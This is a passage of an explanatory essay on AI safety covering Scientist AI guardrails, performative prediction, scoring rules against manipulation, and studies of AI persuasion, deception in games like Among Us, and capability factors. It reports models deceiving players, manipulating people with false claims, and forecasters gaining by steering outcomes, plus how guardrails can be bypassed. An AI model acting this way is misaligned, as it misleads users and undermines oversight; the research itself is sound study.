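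Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012) that people would struggle to check a tool's more complex plans. A driver can check a route quickly, but a plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, and the tool would have to select which ones to mention. Selecting well would require a model of what people care about, and giving an AI such a model was the hard problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

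Karnofsky's tool also offers little protection against cunning. It searches for the best way to achieve a goal the user supplies, and leaves only the execution to the user. A minister who wants to outmaneuver a rival can get a plan from the tool and carry it out personally. Scientist AI goes further by leaving both the goal and the search to separate code. That code can query the predictor about likely consequences, but people can read the code and see what it is searching for.

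The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will turn tools into agents because agents are worth more. A trading program that waits for a human to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. He also argued that agents improve faster than tools because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next. If he is right, even someone who wants only good predictions has a reason to build an agent.

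Bengio and colleagues partly answer the point about learning. Their system could suggest experiments without acting in the world. For each candidate experiment, it would draw a theory from those it rates as plausible, simulate a result, and estimate how much that result would reduce its uncertainty. People would then decide which experiments to carry out. This recovers some of an agent's advantage, but relying on people is slow, and the approach doesn't address the commercial pressure.

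LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail for the agents that others will build anyway. It estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts what the patch would do, and other controls verify the forecast independently. But Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. If agents learn faster than pure predictors, as Branwen argued, a pure predictor will struggle to keep up.

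### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system with no goals affects the world if people read its forecasts. Researchers call a prediction performative if announcing it changes the chance of the event. Suppose a trusted AI announces a probability p that a bank will have a run. Some depositors get scared and withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate announcement is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

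Weighting the Brier score for each outcome by that outcome's probability gives an expected score of:

(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

Lower scores are better. The score is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and it is 0.10 when the forecast is either 0 or 1. The accurate forecast, 0.5, therefore scores worse than any other.

This happens because the Brier score penalises both the gap between the forecast and the true probability and the uncertainty of the event itself. At p = 0.5 the forecast matches the true probability, but the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 90%. The forecast is then off by ten points, but the outcome is much easier to predict. So a system trained only for accuracy, with no goals concerning banks, can earn a better score by causing a panic or by giving false reassurance.

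Whether it learns to do this depends on how the developer trains it. Suppose the developer announces a forecast, records how often runs occur, announces that frequency as the next forecast, and repeats. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining settles on a forecast that is accurate given its own effects, provided that the scoring rule is suitably smooth and curved and that outcomes do not respond too strongly to forecasts. With the Brier score, each percentage point added to the bank forecast must move the true probability by less than one point. Here each point moves it by 0.8 points, so the condition holds. If the first forecast is 20%, the forecast reaches about 47% after ten rounds and continues to rise towards 50%. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with loan applicants who changed their behaviour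 in response to a credit-scoring model.

Suppose instead that the developer adjusts the forecast to improve its public score. A forecast that starts at 45% will drift down to 0%, and one that starts at 55% will climb to 100%. Consequence-invariant training forbids such adjustments, and the example shows why the rule has to cover more than obvious rewards for influence. Even choosing between two finished models by their public track records could favour the one that causes panics.

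The Scientist AI design handles the bank example by treating an announcement as an intervention. Code outside the predictor searches for a value that would still be the predictor's answer after people had heard it, which in this case is 50%. Sometimes several values qualify. If depositors stay calm after any forecast below 50% and panic after any higher one, the true probability might be 10% when they are calm and 90% when they panic. Both 10% and 90% would then be accurate announcements. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the outside code, which must use criteria that people can inspect, such as a lower risk of harm. That seems right, but choosing the announcement with the better result involves a small amount of planning.

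An accurate announcement can also do damage. Suppose the risk of a run is 20% if the AI stays silent and 50% if it announces a 50% risk. The announcement would be accurate, but making it would more than double the risk. The guardrail measures this change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't. Going from 20% to 50% raises the log-odds by about 1.39, and the system withholds its answer if the designers have set the maximum allowed change below that.

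### Changing what earns a reward

Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive to influence events by changing how they score predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and a machine later checks that answer against what happened. Only the hidden answers count toward the oracle's reward, and because nobody reads those, it can't increase its reward by influencing people.

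In the bank example, this oracle would give 20%, the risk if nobody hears a forecast. When people do read it, the risk becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 26%, so the answer is a little too low. The gap is wider if people act on a warning, since a forecast of disaster may lead them to prevent it. The forecast is still useful to a minister who understands that it describes what would happen if nobody read it. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the developer needs a hundred questions for each one that counts. The method also requires that the outcome not depend on other answers that people did read. Armstrong and O'Rorke presented the design without testing it in an experiment. The 2025 plan for Scientist AI uses a less demanding version, which asks the system to answer as if nobody will see its answer. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well the system can model a situation that may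 never have occurred.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could encourage accurate forecasts even when the forecasts affect the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. They proved that when reports do affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is generally inaccurate. But if an event has only two possible outcomes and there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects it, some proper rules bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to accurate.

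The bank example shows how such a rule can work. Let y be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and give the forecaster this reward, where higher is better:

e^(Kp) · (1 + K(y − p))

With K = 80, the best announcement is 55%, which makes the true probability 54%. With K = 400, the best announcement is 51%, which makes it 50.8%. The rule works by imposing a very large penalty for confidently announcing a run when no run follows. But the rewards also become so large that training would be very unstable. At K = 80, a correct forecast of certainty is rewarded about 10³⁴ times as much as a correct forecast of zero. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can, in general, keep the best announcement close to the true probability when there are more than two possible outcomes, so adding "a small run" as a third outcome removes the guarantee. In their numerical simulations of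 simple cases, the best-scoring reports were often substantially wrong.

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. It considers an adviser that predicts the result of each option before someone chooses between them. If refusing the truce would certainly mean more war, while accepting it would give an even chance of peace, an adviser rewarded for accuracy would prefer that the minister refuse, because that outcome is easier to predict. It could persuade the minister to refuse by claiming that the truce is sure to collapse, and nobody could check that claim once the truce had been refused.

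Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and reward each for doing better than the others. No predictor then gains by steering the minister toward an easy question, because the question is easy for the others too. Hudson proved that this removes the incentive to influence the minister's choice. He also trained predictors in a toy environment, where competition made them more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. Of these remedies, his has the most direct experimental support, though the toy environment was far simpler than a real cabinet.

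The same idea works in the bank example if depositors respond to the average of two forecasts, a and b. The first predictor's expected advantage over the second is then:

0.2 · [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)]

Each predictor does best by announcing 50%, whatever the other does. But this assumes that both know the same things. An adviser that knew more than its rival about the war, for instance, could still gain by steering the minister toward a choice where that knowledge would give it an advantage.

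### What a user can add

If all of this works, the system would have no goals of its own and would forecast honestly even when its forecasts affect events. This would remove the danger of an AI adviser quietly steering a minister toward its own ends, and it would give people a trustworthy check on other AI systems.

The predictor would still have the skills that make up cunning. It has to understand lying to forecast what a liar will do, and Bengio and colleagues say that it should be able to model deception and planning in others. They also argue that it would lose none of the predictive ability of an ordinary language model. In principle, a user could recover a language model's next-word predictions by asking the right series of questions, and could then use those predictions to write a demagogue's speech.

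A user could turn a system built only to predict into one that acts. The formal safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues describe how someone might build such an agent. The user repeatedly asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and includes the results in the next question. Bengio and colleagues also warn that people could use the system to model voters and write propaganda tailored to them.

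Bengio and colleagues' main technical defence is to have a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. This could stop someone from getting help with a coup, since the harms they suggest guarding against include the concentration of power in a single actor. It would probably not stop a minister from asking which date for a vote would suit a rival least. A great deal of cunning is part of ordinary politics, and no sensible designer would set the risk limit low enough to block that. Anyone with their own copy of the predictor could also run it without the check, so Bengio and colleagues call for regulation and treaties as well.

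## What honest advice and manipulation have in common

Even a forecaster with no goals has to know how people react to what they hear, and a user can apply that knowledge honestly or dishonestly. An economic model of persuasion separates what an adviser knows from what it wants, which shows how much an honest adviser and a manipulative one have in common.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the model, known as Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. Their example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result in full.

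With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below the threshold. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, correctly concludes that each of these 60 people has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them all.

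The prosecutor has doubled the conviction rate without lying, and the judge's beliefs are accurate. But the judge gains nothing from the investigation, because convicting these 60 people produces 30 wrong verdicts, the same number as acquitting everyone would have.

If p is the share of defendants who are guilty and t is the judge's threshold (with p below t), the best investigation for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for an innocent person with probability

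p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

and the judge convicts a fraction p/t of all defendants. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, these come to 3/7 and 60%.

To design this investigation, the prosecutor has to know the judge well. If the judge requires 60% certainty to convict, an investigation designed for a 50% threshold produces no convictions, while one designed for that judge would produce convictions in 50% of cases. The prosecutor also needs a way to find out the facts, because the misleading investigation is a noisy version of an accurate one, in the sense of Blackwell's theorem. An investigation that couldn't tell the guilty from the innocent would leave the judge 30% sure of guilt every time.

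An honest adviser to the judge needs the same facts, and in this example it needs nothing else, because it can report everything. Real advisers can't report everything, so even honest ones have to understand their listeners. Suppose the minister has ten minutes to discuss the truce and the adviser has read 400 pages of intelligence. To choose what to mention, an honest adviser, like a manipulative one, has to work out what the minister already believes, where the minister is mistaken, and which correction would change the decision.

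The difference is in what each adviser tries to maximise. Let ω be the true state of the world and a(m) the action the listener takes after hearing message m. Let u be the listener's payoff and v the adviser's own. An adviser who serves the listener picks the message that maximises

E[u(a(m), ω)]

and one who serves itself picks the message that maximises

E[v(a(m), ω)]

Both advisers need to estimate which state is likely and how the listener would respond to each message. Anyone with a system that makes both estimates well can turn the honest adviser into the manipulative one by replacing u with v.

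An adviser can serve the listener without being honest. By Blackwell's theorem, an adviser who serves the listener has no reason to hide anything if the listener decides alone and reasons by the rules of probability. But people don't always reason that way. If the minister panics at any mention of casualties, an adviser who wants the best outcome for the minister might leave the casualties out. Honesty therefore also requires a rule against misleading people for their own good. This rule limits what the adviser may say but requires no further skill.

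Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge also knows how the investigation works, an advantage most users of AI lack. The minister, for example, probably doesn't know what the developer rewarded the adviser for. A judge who wrongly trusted the investigation completely would convict everyone it identified as guilty, so the prosecutor could get all 100 defendants convicted.

### Training a model to persuade

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to build environments for testing and training AI persuaders. In each one, a language model called the sender tries to persuade another, called the receiver, to support a claim from an existing collection of arguments, such as posts from online debates. The receiver states its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the sender's score is how far the receiver moves toward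 support.

Over three rounds of messages, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by 1.27 points on average, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B moved it by 0.42. Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples to train an even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to Llama's. Training against one receiver also helped against others. With the better of two training methods in each case, the score rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against a Mistral receiver, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 against a Qwen receiver.

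The reward depended only on the receiver's final position, not on whether the claim was true. In the notation above, the reward was v, and v did not depend on ω. Training took less work because nobody had to find out which claims were true.

The gain was large relative to the small model's starting point, but less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The choice of receiver mattered more. Before any training, the 3-billion-parameter model moved the Mistral receiver further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama receiver. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review transcripts, and their answers suggested that the changes in the Llama receiver's opinions were reasonable in direction and size. But the senders did not try to persuade those people, so the experiment shows only that models can learn to persuade other models.

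### Persuading people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides much better evidence about people. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

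Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining. But post-training mattered more among the most advanced models. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest models of the time would be only 3.2 points more persuasive.

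The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the model being tested wrote at least 12 replies, and the predictor selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a three-point gain from size alone would take about 77 times as much. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

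This method applies the forecaster and loop from the minister's planner to conversation. It added only about 0.6 points on models that large developers had already post-trained. The gain may have been small because this kind of search helps little when the options are similar, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies.

The small model became persuasive only by relying on a much larger model's predictions about people. Anyone who wanted to copy the result would need a similarly good predictor and a great many recorded conversations.

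Changing the instructions took even less effort. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims the model made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions.

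The most persuasive models behaved more like advisers presenting evidence than like con artists, but their evidence was often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

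The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the study with several universities. In its summary of the results, *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI warns against concluding that lies persuade better than facts. It suggests that a model which makes many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. One of the experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of rewarding persuasion, at least in political conversations of this kind.

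The following table, with figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, compares several ways of changing a model.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, with identical post-training | +1.8 | higher |
| Training on the most persuasive conversations as examples | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Picking replies with the persuasion predictor (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
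| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Making a model larger improved both persuasion and accuracy, but post-training could improve either one without the other. This is encouraging for training good judgment without skill at manipulation. Persuasiveness depended heavily on what developers had trained their models to do, so a developer who never rewards persuasion could build a knowledgeable adviser that is much less persuasive than it could have been.

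The same result makes such an adviser easy to turn into a propagandist. The most effective way to persuade people was to give them a lot of relevant information quickly, and a good adviser can already do that. Someone who obtained a wise model would need to add only a predictor of people's reactions and a short loop of code, or perhaps just a different instruction, because the model would already know about politics and economics. The 8-billion-parameter model in the experiment is small enough to run on a laptop, so people whom no developer supervises could do this.

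### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

This would matter less if models could persuade people only of true things. Google DeepMind's "web of lies" test, which Finnveden cited, measures how far a model can shift people's beliefs when it tells the truth and when it lies. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) found that a later model, tested with 100 participants, was more persuasive when it told the truth, as its predecessors had been. These models are now far behind the best, and it is unclear how much of the difference between truth and lies arose because truth is easier to defend and how much because the models had little practice at lying.

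*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when models practise arguing. Models were given a science-fiction story and a hard question about it, with one right answer and one wrong one. A judge, either a person or another model, had to pick the right answer without seeing the story. In "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In "debate", two models argued for opposite answers. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

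Debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For language model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This made the judge less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

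A little algebra shows how more skill can produce worse advice. Say a consultant convinces the judge with probability w₁ when arguing for the right answer and w₀ when arguing for the wrong one. Since each happens half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½ + ½(w₁ − w₀)

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. If a consultant wins 90% of the time when right and 50% when wrong, the judge is accurate 70% of the time. If practice raises these to 98% and 80%, the consultant gets better at arguing for the truth, but the judge's accuracy falls to 59%. By this formula, the measured results imply that consultants convinced human judges 56 percentage points more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but convinced language-model judges only 8 points more often.

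Khan and colleagues suggest that post-training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, so practice had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. If so, some of the advantage of arguing for the truth in tests like "web of lies" reflects how developers happened to train the models, and further training could remove it.

This gives the minister a reason to hear two advisers, one arguing for the truce and one against, because results got worse with a single persuasive adviser. But the judges in the experiment could rely on genuine quotations from the story, and a question about the enemy's intentions has no such text. Khan and colleagues expect debate to help mainly where debaters can point to evidence a judge can verify. They also note that their models already tended toward honesty.

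A later study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), found that models won more often when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings, so this advantage did not come from arguments that looked better. A developer who rewarded models for arguments that look good might therefore reward the insincere ones.

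More recent experiments suggest that much of the protection against falsehoods comes from what the listener already believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models persuaded people of truths and falsehoods equally well when people were unsure of the answer, and did worse with falsehoods only when the person was already confident of the truth. Only about 12% of people's initial answers were both confident and right, because people gave just 21% of them with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

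This is a problem for AI advisers in particular, because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. A minister with firm and accurate knowledge of the enemy could resist a dishonest adviser, but would have little need for advice. In the same experiments, arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. This may be because the models were more persuasive overall, in which case the advantage of truth may shrink further as models improve.

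### Deceiving and detecting deception

Another AI might be able to spot a dishonest adviser even if people can't do so reliably. Detecting a lie is a kind of judgment, so it matters whether models improve faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. Researchers have tested this with *Among Us*, a game in which most players are crewmates with tasks to complete and one or two are secret impostors who try to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject.

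In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games with 18 models. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for deception, based on its wins as an impostor, and one for detection, based on its wins as a crewmate. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning were much better at deception than the others, but at detection, small and older models did about as well as the best. This suggested that AI progress was improving deception more than the judgment needed to detect it.

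But an impostor can win without fooling anyone, for example by killing quickly and staying out of sight. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) therefore measured what the players believed. In 8,718 games with 21 models, it asked each player before and after every discussion how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor that deceives well should leave the crewmates less suspicious of it after a discussion than before.

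When each of the 21 models played against copies of itself, the crewmates on average ended the discussions more suspicious of the impostor, by between half a percentage point and 17 points. Impostors won mainly through numbers and survival. With one impostor, crewmates won about 93% of games, but with two impostors among six players they won 46%.

Mirakhor also had different models play each other and calculated the same kind of ratings as the earlier study. Crewmate ratings correlated strongly with skill at detection (0.81), but impostor ratings correlated only weakly with success at deceiving the crewmates (0.22). Larger open models were better at detection but no better at deception. The earlier conclusion therefore probably came from measuring wins, and on this evidence judgment was ahead of deception.

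*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined what models said in 1,100 games. Models playing impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, and it rarely helped them win.

The lead may be smaller than it looks. Mirakhor's software penalised any player that claimed to have been in a room it had not visited, and made players rewrite any message that scored below zero. That would have made the simplest lie hard to tell. The impostors also had to deceive other language models that had careful records of where everyone had been, and a cabinet minister without such records may be easier to fool.

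Greater ability doesn't seem to make models more honest, either. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested eight recent models in a game where one player has information that the others lack. Every model deceived the other players, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. Within the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, the more capable models were no less deceptive than the cheaper ones. When the other players knew that one of them was informed, but not which one, six of the eight models deceived less often, although Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still did so at high rates. The game was designed to bring out deception, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would deceive a user who asks for advice.

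### Manipulation is not a single skill

The models that are best at one kind of manipulation are not always best at another, which is evidence against a single ability underlying all kinds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes experiments in which ten models tried to influence other language models. One experiment tested whether they could reverse the listener's attitude, and another whether they could change its vote. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest success rate at changing votes, 94%, but the lowest at reversing attitudes, 82%. Size was also a poor guide to success. A model with 36 billion parameters changed votes in 92% of attempts, while GPT-5.2 did so in 65%.

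In this experiment, a low score could mean that a model was bad at manipulation or that its developer had trained it to hold back. Liu and colleagues report, however, that in the laboratory's earlier experiments, models with greater general ability were clearly better at persuading humans. Larger models may not be reliably better at manipulating other models, but this is weak reassurance about how well they could manipulate a minister.

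The laboratory also trained small models to resist persuasion. One of them, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, shifted its position 62% less under pressure afterwards, with no loss on tests of general ability. This shows that developers can train a defence by itself. But the training rewarded the model for keeping its position on topics where it already had a strong view, whether or not the persuader was right. It doesn't teach the model to yield to good arguments and resist bad ones, as a listener with good judgment would.

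*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how often models manipulate rather than how well. It put six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to office work, and ranked them by how often they manipulated in each. The correlation between the rankings averaged only 0.055, so knowing which model manipulated most in one environment was almost no help in predicting which would do so in another. Instructions and incentives had the most effect on manipulation when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while task difficulty had the most effect when they had a reason to misrepresent facts.

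With only six models, individual rankings could easily shift if different ones were selected. But the result makes it harder to treat manipulativeness as one trait that a developer could measure once and then reduce. If the adviser negotiated honestly with the enemy in a test, that would not show that it reports casualty figures honestly to the cabinet.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most direct comparison of manipulative and restrained advice. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to make choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them toward a particular choice. In half of these conversations,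 the model was also told to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these techniques in 30% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 9% when told not to deceive. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how well they persuaded people there, although both changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. In the other areas, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward the favoured investment and at reversing people's preferences between supplements. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

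The restrained version concealed its goal and argued for only one side, so it was not an honest adviser. But the result matters for the minister, whose problem is closest to the policy questions. An adviser trained to avoid using guilt, fear and false promises might still win over as many members of parliament as one that uses them. So a minister with a good case for the truce may lose little by forbidding the adviser to manipulate anyone.

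## Whether AI abilities rise together across tests

If judgment and cunning depend on the same mechanism inside a model, the models best at forecasting truces, for example, should usually also be the best at outmaneuvering cabinet rivals. Scores do rise together on the tests researchers usually give, but few of those tests involve any cunning, and the reason for the pattern is harder to establish.

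### Extracting a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Some tests are harder than others or spread the models out more, so researchers standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation. If three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a forecasting test, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, so the standardised scores are −1, 0 and 1.

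The next step is to find a weight for each test. Multiplying a model's standardised scores by the weights and adding up the results gives one number per model, and researchers choose the weights that make this number vary as much as possible from model to model. If Z is the standardised table and w is the list of weights for k tests, they choose the w that maximises

Var(Zw), subject to w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ² = 1

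The condition on the squares is needed because otherwise making all the weights bigger would increase the variation. Statisticians call this method principal component analysis, and the resulting weighted sum is the first principal component. If its weights are all positive and similar in size, researchers call it a general capability factor, because a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests.

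It helps to see how closely this factor depends on the correlations between tests. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the first component captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first factor captures 54% of the variance across twelve tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5, and 8% across twelve unrelated tests. It summarises the correlations without explaining them, so finding one doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability.

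Greg Burnham applied the method in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He used the data behind the group's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 tests into one score per model. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. The largest was 0.30, for a set of graduate-level science questions, and even the hardest tier of a mathematics test had a weight of 0.19.

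Burnham also found a weaker second component, which is uncorrelated with the first by construction. It gives positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, such as simulated office work, operating a computer or building a factory in a video game, and negative weights to understanding video, predicting simple physics from pictures, and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

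"Claudiness" was only about as large as the biggest components that random numbers might produce, so it is weak evidence on its own. The best reason to take it seriously is that Anthropic was known to be concentrating on agentic coding. Lee's newer breakdown of the index, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, fits the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167.

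The general factor may be somewhat weaker than it appears in these results. Few models have taken every test, so Burnham filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests also have similar scores on others, which is close to what Burnham was trying to find out.

Epoch AI has also measured how closely individual tests correlate, using rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test does.

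### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two worlds that would both produce scores like these. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only increase that ability, and when they succeed, the model gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

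AI abilities have sometimes risen together and sometimes separately. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

In the deep world, the minister can't have an adviser that is excellent at forecasting truces but bad at scheming, because any training that really improved its forecasts would improve its scheming just as much. Developers could still train the adviser to decline to scheme, but they couldn't keep it from knowing how. Training would therefore offer little opportunity for differential development.

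In the contingent world, a developer could leave cunning untrained, and the adviser would stay bad at it. This is better news for anyone who wants judgment first, but Burnham points out that developers would have to pay for every percentage point of improvement on every test. Better coding would not bring good judgment with it, so somebody would have to fund judgment deliberately, as MacAskill proposes for "artificial wisdom". Companies that want AI negotiators and sales agents would presumably fund cunning.

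Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if every skill improved every other. But developers might be getting broad improvements as well.

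The specialisation visible so far is also small. GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering differ by only six points on a scale where both are above 160. An adviser with excellent judgment but little cunning would require a much wider gap than competition between developers has produced. But these developers want their models to be good at both mathematics and software, and none of them was trying to keep a model bad at either.

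### Why correlations can't settle it

A toy calculation shows how easily unrelated abilities can look like one ability. Suppose forecasting and scheming have nothing in common inside the model, but developers work on both, and both scores rise by 10 points a year. Developers release models at a steady rate over three years. Each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, independent of the noise in the other.

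Over three years, the trend spreads the scores evenly across 30 points. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so here it is 900/12 = 75. The noise adds 3² = 9. Only the trend is common to both scores, so the correlation between them is

75 / (75 + 9) ≈ 0.89

That is higher than Epoch's median for tests of the same kind, even though training a model on one of these skills would not improve the other.

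The correlation depends heavily on which models are in the table. If they all came out within one year, the trend would contribute a variance of only 100/12 ≈ 8.3, and the correlation would fall to 0.48. If they came out within six months, it would fall to 0.19. Epoch AI warns about this problem in its data. One test of how long a task models can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

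*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models that had scores on all of five well-known tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The general factor captured 90% of the variation in the original scores. To remove the trend over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below that line. The factor still captured 77% of the variation, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests remained positive, averaging 0.71.

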